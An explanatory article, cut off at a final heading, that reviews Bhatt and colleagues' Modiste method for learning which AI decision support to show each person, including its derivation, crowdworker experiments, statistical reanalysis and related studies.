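# Modiste: Umang Bhatt and colleagues on learning which decision support to give each person

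## What a personalized decision support policy is

A decision support policy is a rule that chooses what help a person sees before making each decision. The help might be a computer model's prediction, a colleague's opinion, or nothing at all. Suppose one radiologist diagnoses chest X-rays better after seeing a model's prediction, while another does better with suggestions from senior radiologists. If their hospital shows everyone the model's prediction, the second radiologist will diagnose less well than they could. The most useful help may also change from one X-ray to the next. A personalized policy therefore chooses help for each person and each case, which is difficult for a new radiologist because no one knows yet what helps them.

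The example and the question come from Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*. They use "form of support" for whatever a person sees before deciding, which may be nothing, and they call a policy personalized when it fits one particular person. Their tool, Modiste (an old word for a dressmaker), learns such a policy while the person works. They claim that personalizing access to support is a way to bring about the "effective and appropriate use" of AI, a phrase from US President Biden's 2023 executive order.

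Umang Bhatt and Valerie Chen contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Katherine Collins, Parameswaran Kamalaruban, Emma Kallina, Adrian Weller and Ameet Talwalkar. The group is from Cambridge, the Alan Turing Institute, New York University and Carnegie Mellon. The paper has three versions, which differ enough that any number quoted from it should be given with the version's date. The April 2023 version aimed to trade accuracy against the cost of support, using a learning algorithm named THREAD and an interface to it named Modiste. The May 2024 version dropped the name THREAD, made accuracy the main objective and treated cost as an extension. The January 2025 version keeps only accuracy. AAAI, a large annual conference on artificial intelligence, published the paper as *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* on 11 April 2025.

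### Inputs, supports and losses

The person faces a classification task. Each input $x$ (an X-ray, a photograph, an exam question) has a correct label $y$ from a fixed set. There are $k$ forms of support, $A_1, \dots, A_k$. Each can be a single item, such as a prediction, or a bundle, such as a prediction with an explanation. The answer that person $h$ gives to input $x$ after seeing support $A_i$ is $h(x, A_i)$.

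The 0-1 loss, $\ell$, is 1 if an answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. It is the simplest choice but fairly crude, because it counts a missed tumour the same as a false alarm.

A policy $\pi$ shows the form of support $A_i$ on input $x$ with probability $\pi_i(x)$. The definition uses probabilities because a learning algorithm sometimes has to experiment. In each round, an input arrives, the policy selects a form of support, the person answers, and the answer incurs a loss of 0 or 1. Modiste revises its policy after every answer, while a static policy stays the same from round to round.

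The expected loss is the person's average error rate when a particular policy chooses the support:

$$L_h(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{A_i \sim \pi(x)}\big[\ell(y, h(x, A_i))\big]\Big]$$

The outer average is over the inputs and labels that the person will meet, and the inner average is over the policy's own randomness. Work on this kind of learning problem more often reports regret, which is how far a learner falls short of the best possible policy. Bhatt and colleagues avoid regret because nobody can know the best policy for a new person. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the error rates, so the shortfall is easy to compute. This shortfall, called excess loss below, is the expected loss minus the lowest loss that any policy could reach for that person.

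### Why the best policy goes input by input

The expected loss looks like something one would have to minimize over a huge space of rules. It comes apart into small, separate problems.

For an input $x$ with label $y$, the inner average is the sum over all supports of $\pi_i(x)\,\ell(y, h(x, A_i))$, which is each support's loss weighted by the chance of showing it.

Next, split the outer average in two: average over the possible labels of a fixed input, then over inputs. The policy sees the input and never the label, so $\pi_i(x)$ is a constant in the first of these averages and can stand outside it. What remains inside is

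$$r_i(x; h) = \mathbb{E}_{y|x}\big[\ell(y, h(x, A_i))\big]$$

Since the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is simply the probability that person $h$ gets input $x$ wrong with support $A_i$. Bhatt and colleagues call it the human prediction error. The expected loss becomes

$$L_h(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(x)\, r_i(x; h)\Big]$$

Now hold one input fixed. The sum is a weighted average of $k$ error rates, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A weighted average cannot fall below its smallest member, and it reaches that member when all the weight sits there. So on this input the policy can do no better than to show, with certainty, the support with the lowest human prediction error. (If two supports tie, either will do.)

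The last step is that the choice on one input puts no restriction on the choice on any other. Making the best choice everywhere therefore minimizes the whole average:

$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\min_{A_i} r_i(x; h)$$

In the appendix to the April 2023 version the authors move $\pi(x)$ outside the average over $x$ on the way to this result. That is a slip, because $\pi(x)$ depends on $x$, but the input-by-input argument gives the same answer without it. The argument does need the choices to be independent of one another. A hospital that could afford only ten senior consultations a day would break it, since a consultation spent on one X-ray would be missing for another. (A price attached to each use of a support, as in the earlier versions, does no such damage: it just adds a number to each error rate before the comparison.)

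Given this result, it is enough to estimate how often a particular person makes mistakes on each type of input under each form of support, instead of searching through policies.

### A person with four topics

For example, one of the simulated people in the April 2023 version answers exam questions on four topics, ranging from elementary mathematics to US foreign policy. The two forms of support are no help and the answer of a large language model (LLM). Bhatt and colleagues took this simulated person's error rates from the real participant who made the fewest mistakes without help.

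| | Error alone | Error with the LLM | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 (alone) |
| Topic 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 (either) |
| Topic 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 (LLM) |
| Topic 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 (LLM) |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.125 |

When the topics are equally common, never showing the LLM's answer gives an expected loss of 0.30, always showing it gives 0.175, and choosing by topic gives 0.125. Choosing by topic does better than always showing the answer only because it hides the answer on the first topic, where seeing it raises this person's error rate from 0.3 to 0.5. The rule "always show" therefore has an excess loss of 0.05 relative to the best this person can do.

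The best support for a person depends on how they answer after seeing it, which depends on when they believe it as well as on what they know. Their unaided skill on a topic is therefore not enough to determine the choice. A second simulated person from the same version has the same error rate as the person in the table, 0.3, when working alone on the first topic, but never errs there with the LLM, so the best choice on that topic is the opposite for the two people. For the second person, the LLM lowers the error rate on every topic, so the best policy is always to show it, and there is nothing to gain from varying the support by topic.

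The policy in the table chooses by topic. A finer policy might do better, because the LLM might have helped with some questions within the first topic. The simulations assume that inputs fall into regions, each with a roughly constant error rate, and a policy that only distinguishes between regions can't take advantage of differences within them.

### Deferring, always showing, and learning from old records

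The most closely related idea is learning to defer, in which a system chooses whether a machine or a human should decide each case. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that routes each case to either an algorithm or a person, and people decide their cases without seeing the algorithm's output. A personalized variant also chooses which person, because one physician may be better with older patients who have several illnesses and another with younger adults.

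For Bhatt and colleagues, the person always makes the decision, whatever the policy shows. A router compares the machine's error rate with the human's, while a support policy compares the human's error rates with and without the machine's answer. The machine's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much its answer helps. A very accurate model is of little use to someone who ignores it, while a mediocre one can help someone who has a good sense of when it is wrong. The two comparisons are the same only for a person who always copies the model's answer.

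Most experiments on AI assistance show every participant the same form of support on every input. In the notation above, this is a policy with $\pi(x) = A_i$ for all $x$. The first two averages in the table, 0.30 and 0.175, are for policies of this kind.

Other researchers do choose which support to give, but they fit the rule for choosing to past decisions before anyone uses it. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated how likely a person was to be right on a case by approximating how that person makes decisions and computing their likely performance on similar cases. They compared this estimate with the AI's likelihood of being correct and tested three ways of using the two to guide people's trust. In an experiment with 293 participants, these methods led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone. Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Towards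 Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learned support policies from records of earlier interactions between people and AI. Their two objectives were accuracy on the task and how much the person learns about it. The expected loss above doesn't account for what the person learns.

### Why learn while the person works

Unlike Bhatt and colleagues' method, both of those methods need existing records. To fill in a table like the one above from old data, someone must already have watched this person answer questions on every topic both with and without the LLM. No such data exist for a new employee, or for an experienced employee on the day a new model arrives. Gao and colleagues' method has the same limit, since they assume that the people who produced the historical data will receive the future cases, and they leave newcomers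 to later work.

A new person could be given a policy learned for someone else. The April 2023 appendix shows that the new person's expected loss would then be at most the sum of three terms: the loss of the person the policy came from, a measure of how differently the two people's answers respond to a change of policy, and the smallest combined loss that any single policy could reach for both. This upper bound is loose. Even for two identical people, it allows an extra error of twice their lowest possible loss, so it cannot show that reusing a policy fails. A stronger reason to doubt that reuse works is that people do differ in how their answers respond to a change of policy, as the two simulated people do on the first topic.

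Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose learning the policy online, that is, from the person's own answers as they come in, starting with no information about them. Early on, the system has to try supports whose effect it does not yet know, and some of these trials will lead to real mistakes. It also has to find out the correct answer soon after each decision, which is easy with exam questions and much harder with X-rays. A compromise would be to start from a policy for the general population and adjust it to the individual, which Bhatt and colleagues mention as a possible extension in the April 2023 version.

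The definition assumes that the list of supports is fixed in advance. A policy can only select from that list, even if some other kind of help would have been better, so specialists in the field have to draw it up well. The definition also assumes that inputs arrive independently from one unchanging distribution. This excludes hospitals whose cases change with the season and tasks in which one decision affects which case comes next.

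The most doubtful assumption is that the person stays the same. Because $h(x, A_i)$ does not depend on time, the error rates are the same on the hundredth question as on the first, with no fatigue or learning. Yet Modiste tells people after each answer whether they were right and whether the support was right, which Bhatt and colleagues say is meant to help people learn whether to rely on the support. Anyone who learns this has new error rates, and the best policy for them may be different by the end of the session. The April 2023 version leaves such changes to future work.

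## What the experiments with people found

In the final version of their paper, Bhatt and colleagues report experiments with 80 US crowdworkers recruited through the online platform Prolific. Thirty labelled 100 images each, and the other fifty answered 60 exam questions each. Pilot studies had suggested that people could make 60 to 100 such decisions in 20 to 40 minutes, the usual length of an online study.

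Each image condition had five people and each question condition had ten. In some conditions, everyone worked alone or always saw the same form of support. Another used a population-wide policy, chosen by majority vote among policies for other people. The last two used Modiste, one with LinUCB, which fits a linear function to a person's errors under each form of support, and the other with KNN, which averages the person's errors on similar earlier inputs. Participants got feedback after every trial. The main measure is the average loss on the last ten trials, when the learner has had most of the session to find a good policy.

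The April 2023 and May 2024 versions give the number of participants as 125, because they include conditions in which the policy also took the price of support into account. (The main results in the May 2024 version cover 110 of these people.)

### Blurred animals

In the image task, participants had to say whether a small photograph showed a bird, a cat, a deer, a frog or a horse. Bhatt and colleagues blurred the pictures and added noise to them, except for the birds, so that people would need help with four of the five animals. They also limited the help on purpose. A simulated model gave the correct label for deer and cats and a wrong label for everything else. The other form of support was a consensus: the spread of labels from about 50 people who had seen the original picture. Participants saw the real spread for horses and frogs, and a flat, uninformative one for the other animals.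 (One sentence in the appendix has horses among the flat ones, presumably a slip for cats.)

Given this design, the best policy for anyone who can't see through the blur is to show the model's label for deer and cats and the consensus for horses and frogs. Birds need no support.

Modiste chose the support using two numbers that place each picture on a map, with similar pictures close together. The map came from an image-recognition network that classified clear animal pictures with 89.5% accuracy. The pictures were blurred only for participants, so the policy had much better information about the animal than they did. This setup favors Modiste, and in practice anyone with such a network could show people its label instead.

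### Exam questions

The question task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of language models, with 15 questions on each of four topics: elementary mathematics, high-school biology, high-school computer science and US foreign policy. Participants knew the topic of each question and had to wait ten seconds before answering, which was meant to make them try the question properly. They saw either no support or the answer given by text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022.

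Bhatt and colleagues chose the topics after pilot studies, wanting most people to do well on some topics but few to do well on all of them. They favoured topics on which the model did well, but deliberately lowered its accuracy in mathematics. On the questions that participants saw, the model was right 29% of the time in mathematics, 89% in biology, 87% in foreign policy and 91% in computer science. Guessing among four options would give 25%. They also favoured foreign policy questions that pilot participants had answered correctly, so that someone who knew the subject could do well without help.

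This task is closer to real use than the image task, because people brought their own knowledge to it and the best policy could differ from person to person. However, the experimenters created the model's weakness in mathematics, which is the main reason a policy would ever hide the model's answer.

### Images: a large gain, the same for everyone

The final version shows the losses only in a plot, but the May 2024 version gives the numbers. It assigns a cost of 0.5 to either form of support on images, so dividing the average cost by 0.5 gives the share of trials with support.

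| Images | Loss, last 10 trials | Loss, all 100 trials | Trials with support (all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Always the model | 0.50 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Always the consensus | 0.32 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Population-wide policy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Modiste with LinUCB | 0.22 | 0.28 | 70% |
| Modiste with KNN | 0.10 | 0.24 | 78% |

Both learners beat every fixed choice. KNN gave support in close to 80% of trials, the share the best policy would give. Its loss over the whole session was higher than at the end, mainly because it picked the support at random for the first 25 trials. If people made errors in those trials at the average rate of the three fixed conditions, about 0.44, their loss afterwards was about 0.17.

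These results are good evidence that choosing support for each input can work with real people, and that 100 trials are enough to learn how when the supports differ this sharply. They are much weaker evidence for personalization, because the best policy was the same for everyone and a single policy written by hand would have been enough.

The comparison with the population-wide policy doesn't change this. That policy had a cost of zero, which implies that it never showed support, so its participants were in effect a second group working alone. With four animals out of five blurred, a majority vote among reasonably good policies should have shown support most of the time. The failure therefore points to a problem with how this baseline was built or trained, and is weak evidence about whether people differ.

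Another reason for caution about KNN's loss of 0.10 is that the network behind the map, on its own, would have done about as well as these participants. It was wrong on about 10.5% of clear pictures, though these came from six kinds of animal rather than five.

### Is KNN really better than LinUCB on images?

Bhatt and colleagues report p below 0.001 for KNN against every other image condition. If two conditions were equally good, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. For the comparison with LinUCB, this result is hard to reproduce from the May 2024 figures.

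Five people with ten trials each give 50 answers per condition, so losses of 0.10 and 0.22 mean 5 and 11 wrong answers. Fisher's exact test, which treats all the answers as independent, gives p of about 0.17 for this difference. A t-test that compares people instead of answers gives p of about 0.16 if the spreads in the table (0.06 for KNN and 0.15 for LinUCB) are standard deviations across people, and about 0.5 if they are standard errors. The spreads can't all be standard errors, because one group of ten people has a spread of 0.19. That would require a standard deviation of 0.60, which is too large for error rates between 0 and 1.

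The results from all 100 trials don't support the claim either. KNN's loss is 0.24 and LinUCB's is 0.28, both with a spread of 0.03, which gives a p of about 0.07 if the spreads are standard deviations. Bhatt and colleagues may have run a different test, such as one that uses the order of the trials, but on these numbers KNN's lead could easily be luck.

The other comparisons hold up better. People gave 5 wrong answers with KNN, compared with 25 when they always saw the model's label and 34 when they worked alone. Both differences are significant well beyond the 0.001 level. With the consensus, people gave 16 wrong answers, and the difference from KNN has a p-value of about 0.01.

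Ten trials per person is also a noisy measure. People who worked alone had a loss of 0.57 over the session and 0.68 at the end, although their support had not changed. They may have got tired, but with so few answers, chance is enough to explain the increase.

### Questions: no gain over always showing the LLM

On questions, the May 2024 version sets the price of the LLM's answer at 0.1.

| Questions | Loss, last 10 trials | Loss, all 60 trials | Trials with the LLM (all) |
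|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Always the LLM | 0.22 | 0.22 | 100% |
| Population-wide policy | 0.33 | 0.34 | 50% |
| Modiste with LinUCB | 0.25 | 0.26 | 50% |
| Modiste with KNN | 0.30 | 0.32 | 60% |

Neither learner beat the simple rule of always showing the LLM's answer. The differences at the end of the session were small enough to be due to chance, but over all 60 questions KNN was worse than the simple rule by 0.10 (p ≈ 0.02 if the spreads are standard deviations).

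The simple rule was hard to beat because people could ignore a bad answer. Someone who copied the LLM every time would have been wrong on about 26% of the questions, but the people who always saw its answers were wrong on 22%, so they must have overruled some of its mistakes. The LLM made most of its mistakes in elementary mathematics, the topic where answers are easiest to check.

Modiste reached its results while showing the LLM less often. The recorded costs imply that in the last ten trials LinUCB showed it about 50% of the time and KNN about 70%. Bhatt and colleagues say that over the whole session Modiste roughly matched the best fixed policy's performance at half the cost, which is fair for LinUCB but overstates KNN's result. The final version drops cost from the problem, so this advantage no longer applies.

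We can test whether Modiste picked the right questions by comparing it with a policy that shows the LLM's answer at random, equally often. Going by the two fixed conditions, a policy that showed the answer at random in 50% of the last ten trials would have a loss halfway between 0.22 and 0.51, or about 0.37. LinUCB's loss was 0.25, so it does seem to have picked questions on which the LLM helped. At 70%, random choice would have a loss of $0.7 \times 0.22 + 0.3 \times 0.51 \approx 0.31$, and KNN's was 0.30. Over the whole session, LinUCB again did better than random choice at its rate of showing the LLM, while KNN and the population-wide policy did not. These comparisons assume that the groups were equally able, which is a lot to assume with ten people in each.

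KNN probably had too little data. Its 25 random trials give about three answers per topic with the LLM and three without it. That is enough to detect that nobody can recognize a blurred frog without the consensus, but not to tell an error rate of 0.3 from one of 0.1.

In the last ten trials, losses varied less between people under Modiste than under the population-wide policy, particularly with KNN, and Bhatt and colleagues see this as a benefit of personalization. This is weak evidence, because ten people who all had a true error rate of 0.30 would still show a spread of about 0.14 by chance on ten questions each. Over all 60 questions, which is a steadier measure, KNN has the largest spread of any accuracy-only condition (0.10, against 0.08 for the population-wide policy and 0.07 for LinUCB).

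The experiment was too small to reliably detect the difference of 0.04 between LinUCB and the always-LLM rule over a session. Going by the reported spreads, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 40 people per condition. Harvard's engineering school describes two larger experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, in which people made decisions about patients with support chosen by reinforcement learning, following the approach of Buçinca and colleagues. In both, policies optimized for accuracy led to significantly more accurate decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. A policy that adapts its support can therefore beat a fixed one, although Modiste's question task doesn't show this.

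### What Modiste learned for three people

A personal policy could have been right for some people even if the averages didn't show it. The April 2023 version gives details for three participants in the question task, whom Bhatt and colleagues selected to show how much people differ. The accuracies below are for questions without the LLM's answer.

| | Mathematics | Biology | Computer science | Foreign policy | LLM shown, last 10 | Loss, last 10 |
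|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant I | 81% | 100% | 86% | 80% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Participant II | 80% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Participant III | 43% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 90% | 0.3 |

Modiste is meant for people like Participant II, who was good at mathematics, where the LLM is bad, and did very badly in two topics where the LLM is good. Participant II saw the LLM about half of the time, as one would expect if the policy had learned this pattern. Participant III struggled with most topics and almost always saw the LLM, which also makes sense. Participant I was about as accurate alone as the LLM was on its good topics, so seeing it half of the time can't have made much difference.

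However, these percentages come from few questions. Each topic had only 15, and people answered fewer questions alone on a weak topic as Modiste got better at spotting it. The 0% scores may be based on only three or four answers, all wrong.

For images, Bhatt and colleagues applied each participant's final policy to 250 new pictures and coloured the map by the support the policy chose for each picture. KNN's maps came closer to the best policy than LinUCB's. All participants had the same target, so the differences between the maps are mostly errors in learning.

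### Real people and simulated ones

Bhatt and colleagues used simulated people to guide several choices in these experiments, including how heavily to weigh the cost of support. They based the simulations on another 20 crowdworkers, ten per task, who received a random form of support on every trial. In the image task, 100 trials spread over five animals and three forms of support leave about seven answers for each combination, and the question task leaves seven or eight.

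That is very little for estimating an error rate. For the simulated person with four topics described earlier, the LLM's harm on the first topic rests on one or two answers. Some of the differences among the simulated people must therefore be noise, which makes personalization look more useful in simulation than it would be for the real people whose answers were used. In the image task, even the best possible policy has a loss of 0.32 for one simulated person in the April 2023 version, which is also odd because the task was built so that the right support nearly reveals the answer.

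People also did things that the simulations left out. An earlier version of the image task had only three animals, and participants worked out which ones were always blurred. They could then guess much better than intended by the authors, who increased the number of animals to five.

Real and simulated people differed most clearly in the effect of $\lambda$, the weight between 0 and 1 that the earlier versions put on errors, with $1 - \lambda$ on the cost of support. In April 2023 the authors found that the choice of $\lambda$ mattered less for real people. The May 2024 figures for whole sessions are mostly consistent with this. On questions, KNN had the same loss (0.32) and cost (0.06) with $\lambda$ at 0.75 as at 1, and its loss on images also stayed the same. The only clear change was for LinUCB on images, where cost fell from 0.35 to 0.25 and loss rose from 0.28 to 0.37 when $\lambda$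 went from 1 to 0.85.

For the question task, the parameter settings are enough to explain this. With $\lambda = 0.75$ and a price of 0.1, the LLM has to lower the estimated error rate by $0.25 \times 0.1 / 0.75 \approx 0.03$ to be worth showing. KNN estimates error rates from the eight most similar past questions. If some of the eight came with the LLM and some without it, the two estimated rates are either equal or at least 0.067 apart, so the price could do little more than break ties. LinUCB's cost-aware setting on questions was $\lambda = 0.95$, which requires an improvement of only about 0.005. These cost-aware conditions were nearly the same as the accuracy-only ones, so they can't show whether people would respond to a price that mattered.

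### Repeating the question task today

The LLM in the question task is now very old. Current models get nearly all questions of this kind right, including the elementary mathematics, so always showing the model's answer would be the best policy for almost everyone. Modiste could at best learn this after random trials in which people made avoidable mistakes. A useful repeat would need questions that current models still get wrong, on topics that some people know better than the models do. Artificially lowering the model's accuracy would still test the learner, but it would show little about whether people need a personal policy for the models they actually use.

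## Does selective access amount to appropriate use of AI?

The claim by Bhatt and colleagues that personalized access to support helps bring about appropriate use of AI rests on four steps:

1. People differ in where support helps them.
2. A learner can discover these differences from a small number of decisions.
3. People should not see support where it does not help them.
4. Withholding it there is at least part of what regulators mean by appropriate use.

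### How many people need a personal policy?

The final version sorts people into three types by their expertise profile, meaning their error rates on each kind of input under each form of support. For "invariant" people, support makes no difference. For "strictly better" people, one form of support is at least as good as the others on every kind of input. For "varying" people, the best form depends on the input.

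Personalization mainly helps the varying type. In the final version's simulations of the question task, KNN ended with an average excess loss of 0.05 for varying people, compared with 0.12 for always showing the LLM's answer. For invariant people, every method came within about 0.01 of the best possible loss. For the strictly better type, KNN's excess loss was 0.05 and each fixed rule's was 0.18, but the fixed rules' losses varied so much from person to person that the difference was not significant. A much simpler system could serve these people by trying each form of support for a while and then keeping the better one.

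Bhatt and colleagues classed most of the real participants who answered exam questions as strictly better with the LLM. The image task made the best form of support vary from one image to another, but in the same way for everyone. The researchers therefore found few people who clearly needed their own policy. It is plausible that people differ, but we don't yet know how often the differences are large enough to matter.

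### Weak skill or misplaced trust?

Suppose an LLM answers 60% of the questions on some topic correctly, and so does each of two people working alone. When shown the LLM's answers, one person copies them all and the other ignores them. Both are still wrong 40% of the time, but the first person's errors now come from misplaced trust, while the second person's still come from weak skill.

Modiste can't tell these people apart, because it learns only from the input, the support it showed and whether the person was wrong. This doesn't matter for choosing between showing and hiding the LLM's answer, because that choice depends only on the error rates. But both people could do much better than either choice allows. If their mistakes are unrelated to the LLM's, someone who always knew whether to believe their own answer or the LLM's would be wrong only when both answers were wrong, which is $0.4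 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ of the time. The first person needs a reason to check the LLM's answers, and the second needs a reason to consider them.

Bhatt and colleagues measure trust after the fact with "reliance sensibility", the share of supported trials in which a person agreed with correct support or disagreed with incorrect support. On the question task in the final version, its correlation with loss was −0.47 for people using KNN and −0.59 for people using LinUCB. They conclude that Modiste worked less well for people who did not rely on support appropriately.

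The correlation is partly built into the measure. Anyone who answers a supported question correctly has either agreed with a correct LLM or disagreed with an incorrect one, so every correct answer counts as sensible. A wrong answer counts as sensible only if the LLM gave a different wrong answer. Reliance sensibility is therefore close to accuracy on supported questions, and more accurate people will tend to have a lower loss. The samples are also small. If each correlation comes from the ten people in that condition, the p-values are about 0.17 and 0.07.

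Bhatt and colleagues concede that they cannot tell how much a participant relied on the LLM, because they don't know what that person would have answered without it. They also say that Modiste accounts only for expertise, and that it is important to understand when people rely too much on support that may be wrong.

The participants' comments are more direct evidence of misplaced trust. One wrote of the AI, "I trusted it too much, instead of thinking the answer through". Another was confident that any answer the AI highlighted would be right, and a third started to second-guess their own answers. This kind of trust could be a particular problem for selective access, because people have more reason to believe what a system shows them if it usually hides bad answers.

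One participant had expected the LLM to be good at mathematics and bad at politics, but found that it struggled with mathematics and did well on everything else. They stopped agreeing with it on mathematics, where they could easily check its work, and relied on it heavily for computer science, which they knew nothing about. They had worked out on their own the rule that Modiste was supposed to learn for them. For someone like this, feedback is enough, and hiding the LLM's answers adds little.

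### Adapting to the person or to the case?

Two later studies by other groups help to separate these. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments with 316 and 964 people mentioned earlier. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictitious person. They received either no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation only on request.

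The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people, assigning the help almost at random, and then used these records to learn which help worked best in each of 64 situations. A situation combined the kind of reasoning a question required, whether the AI was right, the person's initial knowledge, their record on similar questions, and whether they were high or low in "need for cognition". This last is a personality trait: how much someone enjoys thinking hard. One set of policies aimed at accuracy on the current decision, and another at what people could later do without help. The first experiment compared both with always showing a recommendation and an explanation:

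| Share of correct answers | Accuracy policy | Learning policy | Always recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| With help, high need for cognition | 75% | 66% | 67% |
| With help, low need for cognition | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| Later, without help, high need for cognition | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| Later, without help, low need for cognition | 56% | 66% | 64% |

In both groups, the accuracy policy did better than always showing recommendations. In the high group, it also beat the AI alone, which was right 71.4% of the time. In the larger experiment, it did better than either showing only explanations or choosing the help at random.

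For accuracy, the best choices were mostly to show the AI's recommendation when it was right and to give no help when it was wrong. But the accuracy policy knew whether the AI was right on each question, which is unrealistic. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this and say it kept the experiment simple. A real system would have only an estimate, so it could withhold correct answers or show wrong ones.

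These choices were similar for both personality groups. The study's earlier preprint, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports no significant difference between the groups in the help chosen for accuracy (p = 0.10), but a clear one in the help chosen for learning (p = 0.002). The experiments therefore support adapting the help to each case when the goal is accuracy, and suggest that the person matters more when the goal is learning. They can't show how much the person's own record contributed, because no group had a policy that adapted to the case alone.

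Buçinca and colleagues argue that contextual bandits, the kind of method Modiste uses, are too limited for this problem because they treat each decision as independent. However, when optimizing for accuracy, they gave future rewards a weight of zero. Their update rule then becomes

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. $Q(s,a)$ is then just a running estimate of how often people are right in situation $s$ with help $a$, or one minus the human prediction error. Their most successful policy was in effect a contextual-bandit policy fitted to old records.

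Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people online to judge whether statements were true. An AI supplied a calibrated probability $x$ that a statement was true, so 80% of the statements rated 0.8 were true. The researchers estimated $V(x)$, the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing $x$. They used it to predict the accuracy of five designs and then tested them. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

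When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment were less accurate than the AI alone, which is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The best design therefore let the AI decide these cases and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

Modiste never lets the AI decide. Under that restriction, the best design showed the AI's assessment every time, and people who saw it did significantly better than people who didn't. This follows from the shape of $V$, which was convex: the value at an average of two points is never above the average of the values at those points. Suppose a system hides the difference between equal numbers of statements rated 0.5 and 0.9, so that people know only that the average is 0.7. Convexity means that

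$$V(0.7) \le \tfrac{1}{2}V(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}V(0.9)$$

so hiding the difference cannot improve accuracy. Hiding everything is the extreme case. The argument assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the displayed information implies.

This result counts against withholding support, at least when an AI can give a probability with its answer. Participants in Modiste's question task saw the LLM's answer without a reliable probability, so hiding bad answers may have substituted for information they could have used themselves. Agarwal and colleagues also found the opposite of the overtrust in the Modiste comments. Their participants gave too much weight to their own judgment and about the right weight to the AI's, and hiding the AI's assessment would not have corrected this.

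The best design in this study adapts only to the case. The researchers used a single $V$ for everyone, so the study can't show whether some people would need a different rule.

### Feedback, fixed lists and people who learn

Bhatt and colleagues list Modiste's need for immediate feedback as a limitation and suggest extending the method to delayed feedback. In some jobs, though, the feedback never comes. A bank that rejects a loan application doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid, so its records can show mistakes only in the loans it granted. A policy trained on such records could learn to show staff whatever support leads them to reject more applicants.

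The fixed list of supports is another limitation. Bhatt and colleagues say that it may be difficult to draw up and that different people may have access to different supports. A longer list is more likely to contain something useful, but learning which support to give each person then takes longer. In the final version's simulations with four forms of support on exam questions, KNN's loss was 0.11 after 50 decisions, 0.08 after 100 and 0.02 after 250. The real participants answered 60 questions. Bhatt and colleagues also say that people may struggle with many forms of support.

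People also change as they work, like the participant who learned to ignore the AI on mathematics. Both of Modiste's learners give a person's first answers the same weight as their latest ones, so if someone improves halfway through, their early mistakes continue to influence the policy. Giving more weight to recent answers would help, but would leave even less data for each estimate.

A policy can also affect what people learn. If Modiste shows someone the LLM's answer to every biology question because they are weak in biology, they may never get better at it. The results for people low in need for cognition support this concern. After using the policy optimized for accuracy, they answered 56% of later questions correctly without help, compared with 66% after the policy optimized for learning (p = 0.02). The larger experiment found no significant difference between these policies, so the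 size of the effect is uncertain. But if there is such an effect, Modiste's objective does not account for it.

Buçinca and colleagues avoided learning online partly because trying out supports on real decisions can do harm. A policy learned from old records can also be inspected before anyone uses it. Their method doesn't need past records of a new user. It places the person in a group using a short questionnaire and a few questions answered without support, then updates their record on similar questions as they work. This weakens the case for starting from nothing with each person, as Modiste does. But the method still requires up-to-date records of how other people perform with every form of support.

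### Who controls access?

Bhatt and colleagues discuss several ways a system like theirs could do harm. An employer could use it to keep people away from AI in what they call a "big brother" sense. Automated access could also disadvantage people whose observed decisions don't reflect their values. Since personalization requires data about each person, the researchers expect explicit consent to be necessary. They warn that organizations could use the same data to track people or manipulate them into using AI, and that the benefits could go to a privileged few.

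They also accept that people may be owed a justification when a policy bars them from using a model. With Modiste, there would often be little justification to give. During KNN's first 25 trials, the explanation would be that the system picked at random. Later, it might be that the person got two or three similar questions wrong after seeing the model's answer.

Selective access also raises a problem of responsibility. In their appendix, Bhatt and colleagues say that giving no support places liability for the decision squarely on the individual. That is reasonable if the individual chose to work alone, but much less so if a policy withheld a correct diagnosis from a doctor who then made a mistake.

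As a milder option, they suggest adding small obstacles, which they call friction, such as hiding the model's output behind a click. They say this would have the same effect as barring access, but evidence from Buçinca and colleagues suggests otherwise. When people had to request help, those low in need for cognition seldom did, while those high in it were more than twice as likely to ask. A click is therefore close to a ban for some people and a minor inconvenience for others. Friction still seems better than a ban, because anyone who wants the model's output can get it, but its effect would have to be measured for each group.

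### Algorithmic resignation

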